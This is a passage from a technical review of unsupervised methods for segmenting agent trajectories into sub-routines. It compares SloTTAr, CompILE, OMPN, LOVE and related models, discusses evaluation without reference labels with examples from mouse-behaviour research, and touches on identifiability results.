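Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute SloTTAr's success to its access to the whole trajectory, and devised two measures of how much the slots use it. Backward access is the share of steps before a slot's segment on which the slot has an attention weight above 0.8. Forward access is the same share for steps after the segment. Both are averages over all slots.

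In the running example, say slot 2 models steps 5 to 9 and has weights above 0.8 on steps 4 to 8 and step 10. It attends strongly to one of the four earlier steps, so its backward access is 25%. It also attends strongly to one of the three later steps, but the published formula divides by one more than the number of later steps, so its forward access is 25% instead of 33%.

Across the four tasks, forward access averaged 17% to 27% and backward access 8% to 16%. These averages include slots that must score zero, since the first segment has nothing before it and the last has nothing after it, so the slots in between probably score higher. Results vary a lot between training runs. On DoorKey, backward access averaged 8.1% with a standard deviation of 8.8.

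These numbers show that attention extends beyond the segments, but they don't show that this improves the boundaries. The encoder has already mixed information from all steps into each feature vector, so a slot that attended only to its own segment would still have information about the other steps. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to train the same model with later steps hidden and compare the scores.

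Reading the segments off the attention weights would also give a different answer from the masks. Slot 1's mask covers step 4, but slot 2 has an attention weight of more than 0.8 at that step. Because the slots' weights at each step add up to 1, this leaves less than 0.2 for slot 1.

SloTTAr uses later time steps when it groups earlier ones, which limits what its results can show about the agent, as with CompILE's codes. If SloTTAr cuts at step 4 because of what happened at step 9, the cut alone is not evidence of a change inside the policy. A simple check would be to remove everything after step 7 and see whether the boundary stays at step 4.

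### Speed

Parallel processing makes SloTTAr fast. On one graphics card, with Craft episodes of 65 steps, it finished training in 14 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for CompILE and 1 hour 46 minutes for OMPN. It processed about 46,000 steps per second during training, compared with 14,000 for CompILE and 3,000 for OMPN. In 2021, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported that SloTTAr processed thirty times as many steps per second as OMPN. In the later figures given here, it processed about fifteen times as many and trained between seven and eight times as fast.

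The time saved adds up because tuning these models takes many training runs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried up to 300 combinations of settings for each model, with three runs per combination. At the Craft training times, 900 runs would take about 210 hours for SloTTAr and 1,590 hours for OMPN.

The advantage may shrink on long trajectories. A Transformer layer compares every step with every other, so 65 steps require 4,225 comparisons and 1,000 steps require a million. The computation in CompILE's passes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, though it can't process those steps in parallel.

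### Settings that make the method fail

SloTTAr finds sub-routines only within a narrow range of designs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had to restrict the encoder and decoder to one Transformer layer each, because with more layers the model tended to combine information from separate parts of the episode. Slot attention groups steps with similar features, so it can't recover a continuous stretch of time if the features at step 2 are as similar to those at step 11 as to those at step 3.

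The slots also have to be small enough, because with too much capacity the model tends to put the entire trajectory into one slot. CompILE's prior on segment length is meant to prevent a similar collapse into a single segment. The search covered slots of 64, 96 and 128 numbers, and the largest size worked best in three of the four tasks. But a vector of 128 numbers could easily record which of the 244 million possible action sequences took place in the running example. Slot size therefore doesn't rule out the collapse by itself, and a user with new data has to find a size at which training happens to avoid it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose their settings by scoring validation episodes against the reference boundaries, which a user without labels can't do.

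A single round of slot attention was often enough, and more rounds usually made the results slightly worse. All four tasks in the table use one round. This casts doubt on the idea that SloTTAr groups time steps the way slot attention groups pixels. Repeated competition between slots explains much of the grouping in images, and a single round allows little of it. With one round, the query for slot 1 comes entirely from its learned starting values and some noise, so it matches nearly the same features in every trajectory. Those features can include the position codes, in which case slot 1 could simply favour early steps.

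Locatello and colleagues contrast slot attention with "ordered, single-step approaches", in which the centres form a fixed list after training. The chosen version of SloTTAr is closer to these approaches. Its good scores may come more from the ordered slots and contiguous masks than from grouping by similarity. Training it with shared starting values would help distinguish between these explanations, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report no results for that version.

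### Slot-based work since SloTTAr

*Neural Computation* published the SloTTAr paper in 2023. As of October 2026, it appears that no one has independently replicated its Craft and Minigrid results or beaten its scores on the same tasks with a later slot-based model. Researchers have instead applied slots along the time axis to other data.

*Slot-VLM* (2024) prepares video for a language model. One part follows 16 positions in the picture over time and groups similar moments at each position into "event-centric" slots. The evidence that these slots correspond to events is pictures of the attention weights, with no event boundaries to score against. *Action-Slot* (2026), which studies traffic video, explains why image slots don't transfer easily to activities. Image slots are interchangeable, which suits discovering objects, and many video models update their slots frame by frame, although recognising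 an activity requires the whole clip. SloTTAr had already addressed similar difficulties by using ordered slots and a Transformer over the full trajectory.

*Tokens of Motion* (2026) introduces SkillSeg, which segments recorded motion so that a humanoid robot can reuse skills from people. It replaces end positions with a running count. At each step $t$ a network outputs an increment $q_t$ between 0 and 1, a gate $m_t$ sets the increment to zero when nothing is moving, and the model adds them up:

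$$c_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} m_s\,q_s.$$

A step belongs most strongly to the slot whose number is closest to $c_t$. In the running example, the count could stay near 1 while the agent fetches the key, rise to 2 as it turns towards the door, and reach 3 once the door is open. The count can never go down, so a step in the middle of slot 2 can't be assigned to slot 4, as it can with SloTTAr's masks. Neighbouring slots can still share a step during a transition. The slots, like SloTTAr's, are positions in an order. SkillSeg represents what the segments contain with a separate codebook, a learned list of reusable vectors.

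Harvey and colleagues group steps in a way that does aim at kinds. Their method has no slots, but it keeps a list of $K$ prototypes for the whole dataset and computes a table $\Gamma$ of how strongly each step belongs to each prototype. It chooses the table that minimises

$$\langle C,\Gamma\rangle + \alpha\,R_{\text{temp}}(\Gamma) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,q\big).$$

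The first term is the total mismatch between steps and their prototypes. The second penalises nearby steps that belong to different prototypes, which favours contiguous segments without prescribing an order. The third penalises distributions of steps over prototypes that are far from an expected distribution, $q$. A prototype can appear twice in an episode or not at all, so in an episode with two keys, both "fetch a key" segments could have the same number, whereas SloTTAr would use two slots. But this method's results in Craftax showed that the shared list of prototypes doesn't guarantee consistent labels.

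Harvey and colleagues describe SloTTAr as limited because it needs recorded actions and produces only one level of segments. Their experiments in Craftax and Minecraft include CompILE and OMPN but not SloTTAr, so they don't show whether SloTTAr still outperforms those models beyond small grid worlds.

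## Setting the number of sub-routines and selecting a model

CompILE, OMPN and SloTTAr all learn without labelled boundaries, but the researchers who compared them still used the reference segmentation to set the number of sub-routines and to choose which settings and which stage of training to report. Someone segmenting the behaviour of an unfamiliar agent has no such reference.

### The count as supervision

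CompILE needs the number of segments in each trajectory during training, and OMPN needs it after training. For SloTTAr, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues count the sub-routines in every training trajectory but give the model only the share of trajectories with each count. SloTTAr receives no count when segmenting new data.

On DoorKey, however, every trajectory has three sub-routines, so the distribution contains the same information as the exact counts. The distribution is weaker supervision only in tasks where the number of sub-routines varies. Someone also has to count sub-routines by hand to get the distribution, but a user could probably estimate it from a hundred episodes, which is far less work than marking boundaries in ten thousand.

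SloTTAr has one more slot than it needs on DoorKey (four for three sub-routines), so it has to learn when to stop. Its training loss comes from PonderNet, a 2021 method for learning how many steps of computation to spend on each input. Each slot $k$ outputs a halting probability $\lambda_k$, the probability that the episode needs no further slots. The probability of stopping exactly at slot $k$ is then

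$$p_k = \lambda_k \prod_{j<k}(1-\lambda_j), \qquad p_{\text{halt}}(k) = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'}}.$$

Suppose three slots have halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The model stops at slot 1 with probability 0.1. It stops at slot 2 only if it continues past slot 1, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It stops at slot 3 only if it continues past both earlier slots, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.928, gives 0.11, 0.19 and 0.70.

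The loss uses these numbers twice:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} p_{\text{halt}}(k)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\text{slots } 1,\dots,k) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{halt}}\,\|\,p_e\big).$$

The first term reconstructs the actions with one slot, then with two and so on, and weights each reconstruction loss by the probability of stopping there. In the running example, slot 1 covers only steps 1 to 4. If the model stops after slot 1, the other eight steps have no action scores, so all five actions are equally likely and each of those steps has a loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61. If every covered step has a loss of 0.1, the average loss per step is 1.11 with one slot, 0.48 with two and 0.10 with three. Weighting these by the stopping probabilities 0.11, 0.19 and 0.70 gives 0.28. Shifting the weight towards three slots would lower the loss, but so would stretching slot 1 over the whole episode, if it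 could reconstruct all the actions.

The second term favours the first of these solutions. It measures how far the halting distribution is from $p_e$, the distribution of counts in the training data. For DoorKey, $p_e$ assigns probability 1 to a count of three. The divergence is 1.97 with the weights above, and falls to 0.07 if the halting probabilities change to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99.

On new data, SloTTAr samples its stopping point from the halting probabilities. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the first three slots, it stops after one slot in 10% of runs, stops after two in 18%, and continues past the third in 7%. The same trajectory can therefore be split into a different number of segments from one run to the next. This hardly matters if training has pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a user should check that it has.

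### What the count contributes

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the second term by setting $\beta$ to 0. Boundary F1 fell from 91.7 to 72.2 on DoorKey and from 92.7 to 75.1 on UnlockPickup. Alignment accuracy on DoorKey fell by 30 points to 63.9, and its standard deviation between training runs rose from one point to 16.

Without the prior on the number of sub-routines, SloTTAr performs at the level of CompILE on DoorKey. On UnlockPickup, it still leads CompILE by nine F1 points, down from 27 with the prior, even though CompILE is given the exact number. The prior therefore accounts for all of SloTTAr's advantage on DoorKey and about two thirds of it on UnlockPickup. The remaining nine points are better evidence for the architecture, because SloTTAr has less information than CompILE in that comparison.

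The number of sub-routines per episode varies in two other Minigrid tasks, from four to five in BlockedUnlockPickup and from four to nine in KeyCorridor. The reference for KeyCorridor has only three kinds of sub-routine (picking up the key, opening a door and picking up the ball), so its episodes must contain repeats. CompILE and OMPN received the exact count for each trajectory, whereas SloTTAr received only the distribution of counts. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

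| Task | Measure | CompILE | OMPN | SloTTAr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockedUnlockPickup | F1 | 9.2 (3.3) | 55.8 (11.3) | 41.4 (3.5) |
| | Alignment | 19.9 (0.3) | 45.8 (8.7) | 63.5 (0.1) |
| KeyCorridor | F1 | 0.0 (0.0) | 48.9 (18.3) | 48.8 (5.8) |
| | Alignment | 44.8 (0.0) | 41.6 (2.6) | 38.0 (6.0) |

CompILE and SloTTAr do much worse here than on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, where the count is fixed. OMPN's F1 is about as low as it was on those two tasks, but its alignment accuracy falls from around 60 to below 46. Not knowing the count can't be the only reason for the lower scores, because CompILE receives the right number for every episode and still fails. These episodes also have more parts, which may make them harder in other ways. Giving SloTTAr the exact counts would help separate the two causes, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't report that experiment.

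CompILE has the worst F1 on KeyCorridor and the best alignment accuracy. A model that finds no boundaries can get this combination. If it assigned all twelve steps of the running example to segment 2, its F1 would be 0, but 42% of the steps would have the right index. CompILE's scores on KeyCorridor barely differ between training runs, so it probably learned the same uninformative segmentation each time. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues write that SloTTAr significantly outperforms CompILE on both tasks, but on KeyCorridor this is true only of F1.

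On BlockedUnlockPickup, OMPN leads by 14 points on F1, while SloTTAr leads by 18 points on alignment accuracy. Such a reversal can occur, for example, in a 20-step episode with reference boundaries at 4, 8, 12 and 16, when two models each predict four boundaries.

| Predicted boundaries | F1, tolerance 1 | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 16, 18 | 75 | 30 |
| 6, 10, 14, 18 | 0 | 60 |

The first model finds three of the four boundaries exactly but misses the one at step 4, so most of its later segments are numbered wrongly. The second model places every boundary two steps late, which is outside the tolerance, but still puts most steps in the right segment. Errors like these could produce the results on BlockedUnlockPickup, but we can't tell from the averages which ones the models made. The first model is better for finding when a behaviour ends, and the second for estimating how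 far through the task the agent was at a given moment.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call all three models' segmentation of KeyCorridor "rather poor" and take it as a sign that current methods have limited ability to recover meaningful parts with so little supervision.

### Choosing settings with the reference at hand

SloTTAr's published score also depends on settings such as the size of the slots, the learning rate and $\beta$. For the fixed-count tasks, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried 300 randomly chosen combinations out of the 2,916 in their search ranges and kept the one with the highest average of F1 and alignment accuracy on 1,000 validation trajectories. Both scores require the reference boundaries. Their average also determined when to stop each training run, up to a limit of 100 passes through the data.

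They tuned CompILE and OMPN in the same way, so the comparison between the models is fair. They also trained the chosen configuration five times, so the results don't depend on a single lucky run, and scored it on separate test trajectories. But the results apply to cases where someone can recognise a good segmentation, and may overstate how well each method works otherwise.

The best settings differ between tasks, so a user can't copy them from one task to another. The chosen $\beta$ is 0.1 on DoorKey, 1.0 on UnlockPickup and 0.05 on BlockedUnlockPickup. With a new agent, the user would have to guess $\beta$ and the stopping point, and wouldn't know whether the resulting model scores 92 or 72. The reconstruction loss can be computed without labels, but it can also be low for a model that puts the whole episode into one segment.

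A small labelled sample would help. If F1 varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 50 labelled episodes has a standard error of about four points. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 92 from one of 72, but not to rank 300 configurations whose scores are mostly close together.

### Letting the number of skills grow

The number of kinds of sub-routine is a separate unknown. Villecroze and colleagues address it with Bayesian nonparametrics, a family of statistical models that can add components as the data require. Their prior works like breaking pieces off a stick of length 1. Each skill takes a random fraction $v_k$ of what is left, and the length of its piece, $w_k$, is the probability that the agent chooses that skill:

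$$w_k = v_k \prod_{j<k}(1-v_j).$$

This has the same form as SloTTAr's halting probabilities. Fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give pieces of 0.1, 0.18 and 0.648, leaving 0.072 for all further skills. But this formula describes how often each kind of skill occurs in the whole dataset, not how many segments one episode has, as SloTTAr's does.

The prior allows infinitely many skills, but a computer can train only a finite number, so Villecroze and colleagues start with $K$ skills and check at regular intervals how much the model uses each one. A skill's usage is the share of time steps at which it gives the recorded action a higher probability than any other skill does. If every skill has a usage of at least $0.5/K$, the model adds another. With four skills, the threshold is 12.5%. Usages of 35%, 25%, 22% and 18% would lead to a fifth skill, but 40%, 30%, 22% and 8% would not, because the model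 already has a skill it rarely uses.

The user no longer sets $K$ but does set the factor of 0.5. The rule also doesn't distinguish an unneeded skill from one that is rarely used. If an agent opens a chest in a few episodes and the model learns a skill for that, the skill's low usage would stop the model from adding more skills, even if another skill still mixed two different behaviours.

Villecroze and colleagues tested the method on a task that requires a known number of skills. The agent receives a message at the first step and must repeat it at the fifth, when the message is no longer visible. A policy without memory can solve this only by choosing a different skill for each possible message. The method found at least as many skills as necessary, and at most one more.

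They also extracted skills from expert play in Atari games and gave them to a new agent as extra actions. In all but two games, the version that sets $K$ automatically earned about as much reward as the best of several fixed values. The number of segments doesn't have to be set either, because their model determines at every step whether the current skill stops. In the CompILE version, Villecroze and colleagues fixed the number of segments at seven for every Atari run.

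The Atari results show that the skills are useful to a learner. Villecroze and colleagues did not compare the boundaries with a reference, so we don't know whether the method finds the parts a person would name.

### How neuroscientists segment behaviour without a reference

Researchers who study animals have long worked without a reference segmentation, because no one can look up which sub-routine a mouse was executing. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) segments video of freely moving mice. A neural network first tracks points on the body, such as the ears and the base of the tail. A separate model then assigns each frame to a syllable, which is a recurring movement such as a turn or a rear. Each syllable has its own rule for predicting the next pose from the previous three.

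Keypoint-MoSeq infers the number of syllables, up to 100, with a prior related to the one Villecroze and colleagues use. It does not infer how long syllables should last. A "stickiness" setting makes the model more likely to stay in the current syllable, and Weinreb and colleagues adjusted it for each dataset of mouse behaviour until the median syllable lasted about 400 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, that is 12 frames, which requires about a 94% chance of staying at each frame if that chance is constant.

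The choice of timescale affects how many sub-routines the model produces. When Weinreb and colleagues applied Keypoint-MoSeq to walking flies, a short timescale divided each stride into six movements. Longer timescales reduced this to two and then to one. All three descriptions fit the way a fly walks, so the correct number of parts depends on the timescale chosen.

The number of sub-routines found also depends on the kind of recording. Keypoint-MoSeq found about 25 syllables in mice filmed from above, while the original MoSeq found about 50 in depth video. With points tracked in three dimensions, a single syllable for rearing split into six. The transitions between syllables still came at similar times, which suggests that the boundaries are more reliable than the number of syllable types.

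### Checks against other signals

One can test boundaries without labels by comparing them with a signal that the model never received. Weinreb and colleagues attached motion sensors to the heads of mice and found that acceleration and head direction tended to change suddenly at syllable boundaries. They also measured dopamine in a brain region important for selecting actions, and found that it usually rose at the start of a syllable. The pattern changed when they aligned the measurements to random moments within syllables instead. For three other segmentation methods, switching to random moments made little difference, so their boundaries carried little information about the timing of the dopamine signal.

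The dopamine result is more informative than the motion-sensor result for explaining behaviour, because dopamine is part of the process that produces the movements, whereas a head sensor measures the same movements as the video. A correlation with dopamine doesn't show that the brain selects syllables one by one, however. An artificial agent's network activity could serve the same purpose as the dopamine measurements.

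Weinreb and colleagues also ran Keypoint-MoSeq on synthetic data that resembled mouse movement but had no division into parts, and the model did not find distinct syllables. This control would be easy to repeat with agents, and OMPN's top-$K$ rule would fail it.

### Stability across runs and methods

Keypoint-MoSeq produces slightly different segmentations when it starts from different random numbers, so users train it several times and choose among the results. A common way to choose would be held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model assigns to data it has not seen. For Keypoint-MoSeq this is too hard to compute. Weinreb and colleagues instead score each run by how well its movement rules, $\theta_i$, predict the poses $x_j$ that the other runs inferred:

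$$\text{score}(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \log P(x_j \mid \theta_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, 20 in their test. Runs that resemble the others tend to get higher scores than unusual ones. Users can also keep all the runs and repeat any later analysis on each, which shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of run.

A simpler version for the agents in this field treats one run as the reference for another and computes boundary F1. If three runs cut the running example at 4 and 9, at 4 and 9, and at 5 and 7, the three pairs of runs have F1 scores of 100, 50 and 50 at tolerance 1. The average is 67, compared with 49 for random pairs of cuts scored against the reference.

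Agreement between different methods is a harder test, and methods often fail it in animal research. In *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025) applied four methods to the same mouse videos. B-SOiD, which groups moments with similar features, found 12 kinds of behaviour, and Keypoint-MoSeq found 24. The other two, BFA and VAME, require the user to choose the number, and Mlost and colleagues chose 25 and 40 respectively, following the developers' advice. That advice leaves room for very different choices. *Analysis of behavioral flow resolves latent phenotypes* reports running VAME with either 80 or 25 clusters.

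The same method can produce states of different durations in different laboratories. States from B-SOiD and VAME typically lasted no more than 100 milliseconds in Weinreb and colleagues' data, but Mlost and colleagues measured medians of about 450 milliseconds for both methods.

When methods disagree, a score that needs no labels may rank the wrong one highest. Mlost and colleagues computed the silhouette score for four methods. This score is high when moments in the same cluster are close together and far from other clusters. B-SOiD scored highest and Keypoint-MoSeq clearly lowest, but the two tied for first when they compared the clusters with a person's labels. The silhouette score suits methods that group similar moments, whereas Keypoint-MoSeq is designed to find sequences of movement. They also computed the score on each method's own features, so the four scores do not measure distance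 in the same space.

Scores based on labels can also mislead when the clusterings being compared have different numbers of clusters. In simulated data, most of the measures that Mlost and colleagues tried gave a higher score to a finely divided clustering that was only 50% accurate than to a coarser one that was 75% accurate. They recommend a modified version of the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether pairs of moments belong together in both segmentations and corrects for chance. It was the only measure they tried whose score did not depend on the number of clusters when assignments were random.

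Researchers can also check whether each sub-routine recurs in different individuals. When Mlost and colleagues compared three ordinary mice, nine of VAME's 40 behaviours occurred too rarely to analyse, which suggests that 40 was too many. For an agent, researchers can run the same check across episodes.

Some apparent agreement between methods comes from how researchers configure them. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy* set Keypoint-MoSeq's stickiness so that its syllables would be about as long as VAME's segments. The similar durations in that study are therefore not evidence that the two methods found the same sub-routines.

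A model can also give stable results across training runs and still segment trajectories poorly. On KeyCorridor, CompILE's F1 was 0 in all five training runs, and its alignment accuracy varied by only a hundredth of a point. OMPN's F1 averaged 49 and varied by 18 points. Someone without labels who chose the more consistent model would have kept CompILE, which found no boundaries.

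## Why fitting the data does not single out meaningful parts

Choosing the segmentation that best helps a model predict the recorded actions often fails to find meaningful sub-routines. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Options via Compression* that a model can reproduce the data perfectly by learning one skill (their term for a sub-routine) for each whole trajectory, or a separate skill for every action. They therefore call the training objective underspecified, meaning that many segmentations satisfy it equally well, including useless ones.

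CompILE's prior on segment length is meant to discourage the same two extremes. Jiang and colleagues' method, LOVE (Learning Options Via comprEssion), instead penalizes the information needed to describe a trajectory as a sequence of skills.

### Variational Temporal Abstraction

LOVE builds on a model of video and other sequences that Kim, Ahn and Bengio (2019) introduced in *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (VTA). The model assumes that each step of a sequence arises as follows:

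1. A binary variable $m_t$ determines whether a new segment starts.
2. If one does, the model draws a new code $z_t$. Otherwise it copies the previous code.
3. The model updates an internal summary $h_t$ from the code and the earlier steps of the segment.
4. It generates the observation $x_t$ from the summary.

In the running example, $m_t$ would be 1 at steps 1, 5 and 10 and 0 everywhere else. CompILE needs the number of segments in advance, whereas VTA infers both their number and their positions, but Kim and colleagues set a maximum number of segments and a maximum length. For 20-frame videos of balls bouncing in a box, they allowed at most five segments of at most ten frames each. These limits rule out both one segment per frame and one segment for the whole video. Without them, VTA failed to divide the videos properly and became an ordinary model with no segments.

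Kim and colleagues also trained VTA and a model without segments on views from an agent moving through a 3D maze. The two models reached similar values of the training objective, a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that VTA finds structure without losing accuracy. There was also almost no reason to prefer the segmented model based on the objective alone.

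Jiang and colleagues adapted VTA to predict actions from states. Their version has a skill policy, which chooses actions given a code and the current state, and a termination policy, which decides when a skill stops. A third network infers the codes from the whole trajectory. The termination policy receives only the states up to the current step, so after training, later events can't move a boundary, whereas they can in CompILE and SloTTAr. Jiang and colleagues also removed the limits on the number and length of segments, since users can't be expected to know good values in advance.

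### A price for each segment

Once LOVE has learned its skills, it can describe a trajectory by listing only the code at the start of each segment. The skill policy fills in the actions and the termination policy determines where each segment ends. The most efficient message uses $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits for a code with frequency $p(z)$, so common skills are cheap to mention. The average length of the message for one trajectory is then

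$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = n_s\,H(Z),$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of segments per trajectory and $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the codes across all segments in the dataset. LOVE minimises this length while keeping the reconstruction loss below a fixed limit.

In an invented dataset, an agent moves in four directions, and its behaviour consists of four parts, each a fixed sequence of five moves. Every trajectory joins two parts, and all 16 ordered pairs are equally common. The four parts together use each direction equally often. If the prior for each code can depend on earlier codes, as in VTA, then codes for single steps, parts or whole trajectories can all give every trajectory its true probability of 1/16, so their likelihoods are identical.

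| What a code stands for | Segments per trajectory | Number of codes | Message per trajectory | Describing the codes | Total for 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | 4 | 10 × 2 = 20 bits | 8 bits | 2,008 bits |
| One part | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 bits | 40 bits | 440 bits |
| A whole trajectory | 1 | 16 | 1 × 4 = 4 bits | 320 bits | 720 bits |

LOVE's penalty is the message length in the fourth column. It is clearly higher for single-step codes, but it is 4 bits both for codes for parts and for codes for whole trajectories. These two differ in the number of bits needed to describe the codes themselves, shown in the fifth column, assuming each move takes 2 bits to write out. Whole trajectories need 16 descriptions of ten moves each, while the parts need only four descriptions of five moves each.

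### Why shorter messages never favour splitting

The tie in this example is the best result that parts can achieve when every trajectory has the same number of them. Suppose each trajectory has $M$ parts with codes $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$. One could instead give every distinct sequence of parts its own code, at a cost of $H(Z_1,\dots,Z_M)$ bits per trajectory. Two standard properties of entropy imply that

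$$H(Z_1,\dots,Z_M) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(Z_i) \;\le\; M\,H(Z).$$

The first inequality, called subadditivity, holds because describing several variables together never takes more bits than describing them separately, and takes fewer if they are related. The second holds because mixing the codes from all positions never reduces the average uncertainty. The right-hand side is LOVE's penalty for parts, so merging the parts into one code per trajectory never increases the penalty. The two sides are equal only if the parts are independent and each is equally frequent in every position.

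Real tasks rarely meet this condition. In DoorKey, the same three parts always come in the same order. Giving each part its own code takes 3 × 1.58 ≈ 4.75 bits per episode, whereas a single code for the whole episode takes zero bits because it never varies.

Even when the penalty includes the bits needed to describe the codes, it can favour whole-trajectory codes if the choice of one part depends on the part before it. Suppose each part in the invented dataset can be followed by only two others, so only eight of the 16 pairs occur. Whole-trajectory codes then take 3 bits per trajectory plus 160 bits for the descriptions, while codes for parts take 4 bits per trajectory plus 40. Codes for parts take fewer bits in total for small datasets, but whole-trajectory codes take fewer beyond 120 trajectories. A code that took account of the previous part would correct this, since the second part would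 then take only 1 bit, but LOVE's penalty uses only the overall frequency of each skill.

This argument works only if every trajectory has the same number of parts, because the penalty doesn't count the information about how many segments a trajectory has. If half the episodes contain a single part once and the other half contain it twice, coding the part takes one code and 0 bits, whereas coding whole trajectories takes two codes and 1 bit. LOVE can therefore favour splitting when the same part recurs a varying number of times.

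The penalty can also fall to zero if the current state is always enough to predict the next action, because a single skill can then reproduce every trajectory in the dataset. Agent B from the first section, which reacts only to what it sees and holds, would fit this description. A flexible enough version of LOVE would not need to cut Agent B's behaviour anywhere, and treating it as one skill would be a fair account of an agent that follows one rule throughout. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, though, the recorded states leave out the instruction naming the next object, so the codes have to supply that information.

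Other constraints must therefore prevent LOVE from merging everything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise the length of the message but not the length of the model. They rely instead on evidence that training tends to lead neural networks to simple solutions, and leave a direct penalty on model length to future work. Their experiments also allow only ten codes, which matters a great deal in a grid world with random layouts, because ten codes can't represent thousands of different whole trajectories. An unlimited number of codes, which the Bayesian prior of Villecroze and colleagues permits in principle, would weaken this protection.

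In the grid world, LOVE also requires every skill to last at least three steps during training. The penalty discourages single-step skills, but Jiang and colleagues found that training could still get stuck on them. The minimum length therefore helps with optimisation, unlike the limit on codes, which deals with a gap in the objective.

### How well LOVE finds the boundaries

Jiang and colleagues first compared LOVE with VTA on sequences of coloured frames. In Simple Colors, each sequence consists of six patterns, and each pattern is three frames of yellow, blue or green. Both models fitted the data about equally well, with average losses of 2,838 for LOVE and 2,868 for VTA and a standard deviation of 43 across VTA's training runs. But LOVE had a boundary F1 of 91, compared with 82 for VTA. On Conditional Colors, where the colour of a pattern can depend on the one before, LOVE scored 90 and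 VTA 83.

The patterns in Simple Colors are independent, so coding the patterns and coding whole sequences again give the same message length, at best 6.32 nats per sequence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). However, LOVE has only ten codes, too few to give each of the 729 possible sequences its own. With a fixed weight on the penalty, LOVE's F1 on Conditional Colors ranged from 82 to 92 depending on the weight. Adjusting the weight automatically during training raised it to 99. In rare cases, LOVE gave the penalty too much weight and produced messages shorter than the theoretical best by reconstructing the frames imperfectly.

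The main test used the "pick up" task from CompILE's grid world, with 2,000 demonstrations in which a search algorithm collects three objects. Besides VTA, Jiang and colleagues tested DDO (discovery of deep options), another method that fits skills by maximising likelihood. They trained each model three times and kept the run that did best on the model's own objective, so choosing a run didn't require labels.

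| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 19 | 100 | 32 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 26 | 53 | 35 |
| VTA | 19 | 99 | 32 |
| VTA, skills of at least three steps | 27 | 53 | 36 |
| LOVE | 90 | 94 | 92 |

Without a minimum skill length, DDO and VTA learned skills that lasted a single action. They found nearly every boundary because they cut almost everywhere. Yet all the models learned to reconstruct the demonstrations, which is direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good boundaries.

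Every model had access to the pickup actions that mark the boundaries in this task, but a minimum skill length wasn't enough to make the baselines use them. The comparison is less conclusive about VTA as Kim and colleagues designed it, because Jiang and colleagues had removed the limits that kept it from collapsing. They didn't compare LOVE with CompILE, whose code was not public.

### Learning new tasks

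Jiang and colleagues then gave the skills to new agents as extra actions. The agents had to collect three or five objects in order, and were rewarded either for each object or only at the end. Agents using LOVE learned at least as fast as those using the other methods in all four settings.

With three objects, DDO with the minimum length did about as well as LOVE. With five objects and a reward for each, DDO also solved the task eventually but needed more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. When the only reward came after all five objects, only LOVE's agents earned any. VTA's skills gave no benefit in any setting.

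The result also held for image observations. In a 3D version of the task, LOVE learned skills from demonstrations of collecting two objects, and a new agent used those skills to collect four objects almost perfectly. DDO made some progress but needed far more experience.

These experiments suggest that compression helps find reusable skills when the demonstrations solve related tasks in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may not work as well on general collections of behaviour, where the skills could reproduce noise or unhelpful habits.

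### An impossibility result for factors

Researchers who study images have a similar problem when they look for disentangled representations, in which each number in a code stands for one property of the scene, such as an object's position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning such representations without labels is impossible unless the researcher makes assumptions, called inductive biases, about both the model and the data.

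Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions in an image are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the two diagonal coordinates are also independent and have the same distributions. A model that uses the diagonals can therefore generate the same images equally often, although changing either of its coordinates changes both of the original ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general argument that two models can produce identical data even though every factor of one is entangled with every factor of the other, so the data can't show which is right.

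The theorem concerns factors behind separate observations, so it does not apply directly to sub-routines in a trajectory, where the order of events gives extra information. But the invented dataset above is a close analogue, because explaining it with parts or with whole trajectories gives the data the same probability. CompILE's prior on segment length, SloTTAr's ordered slots and LOVE's penalty are inductive biases that favour some of these explanations over others. CompILE improves greatly when given the correct codes, and SloTTAr does worse without the sub-routine counts, which is consistent with the data alone not being enough to identify the parts.

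Locatello and colleagues also trained many models and could not identify the well-disentangled ones without supervision. A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, just as boundary F1 and alignment accuracy can disagree about segmentations.

### When switching models are identifiable

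Stronger assumptions can make the parts recoverable. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameters, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the codes. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, prove this for a type of Markov switching model. At each step a hidden regime $k$ selects the rule that produces the next state:

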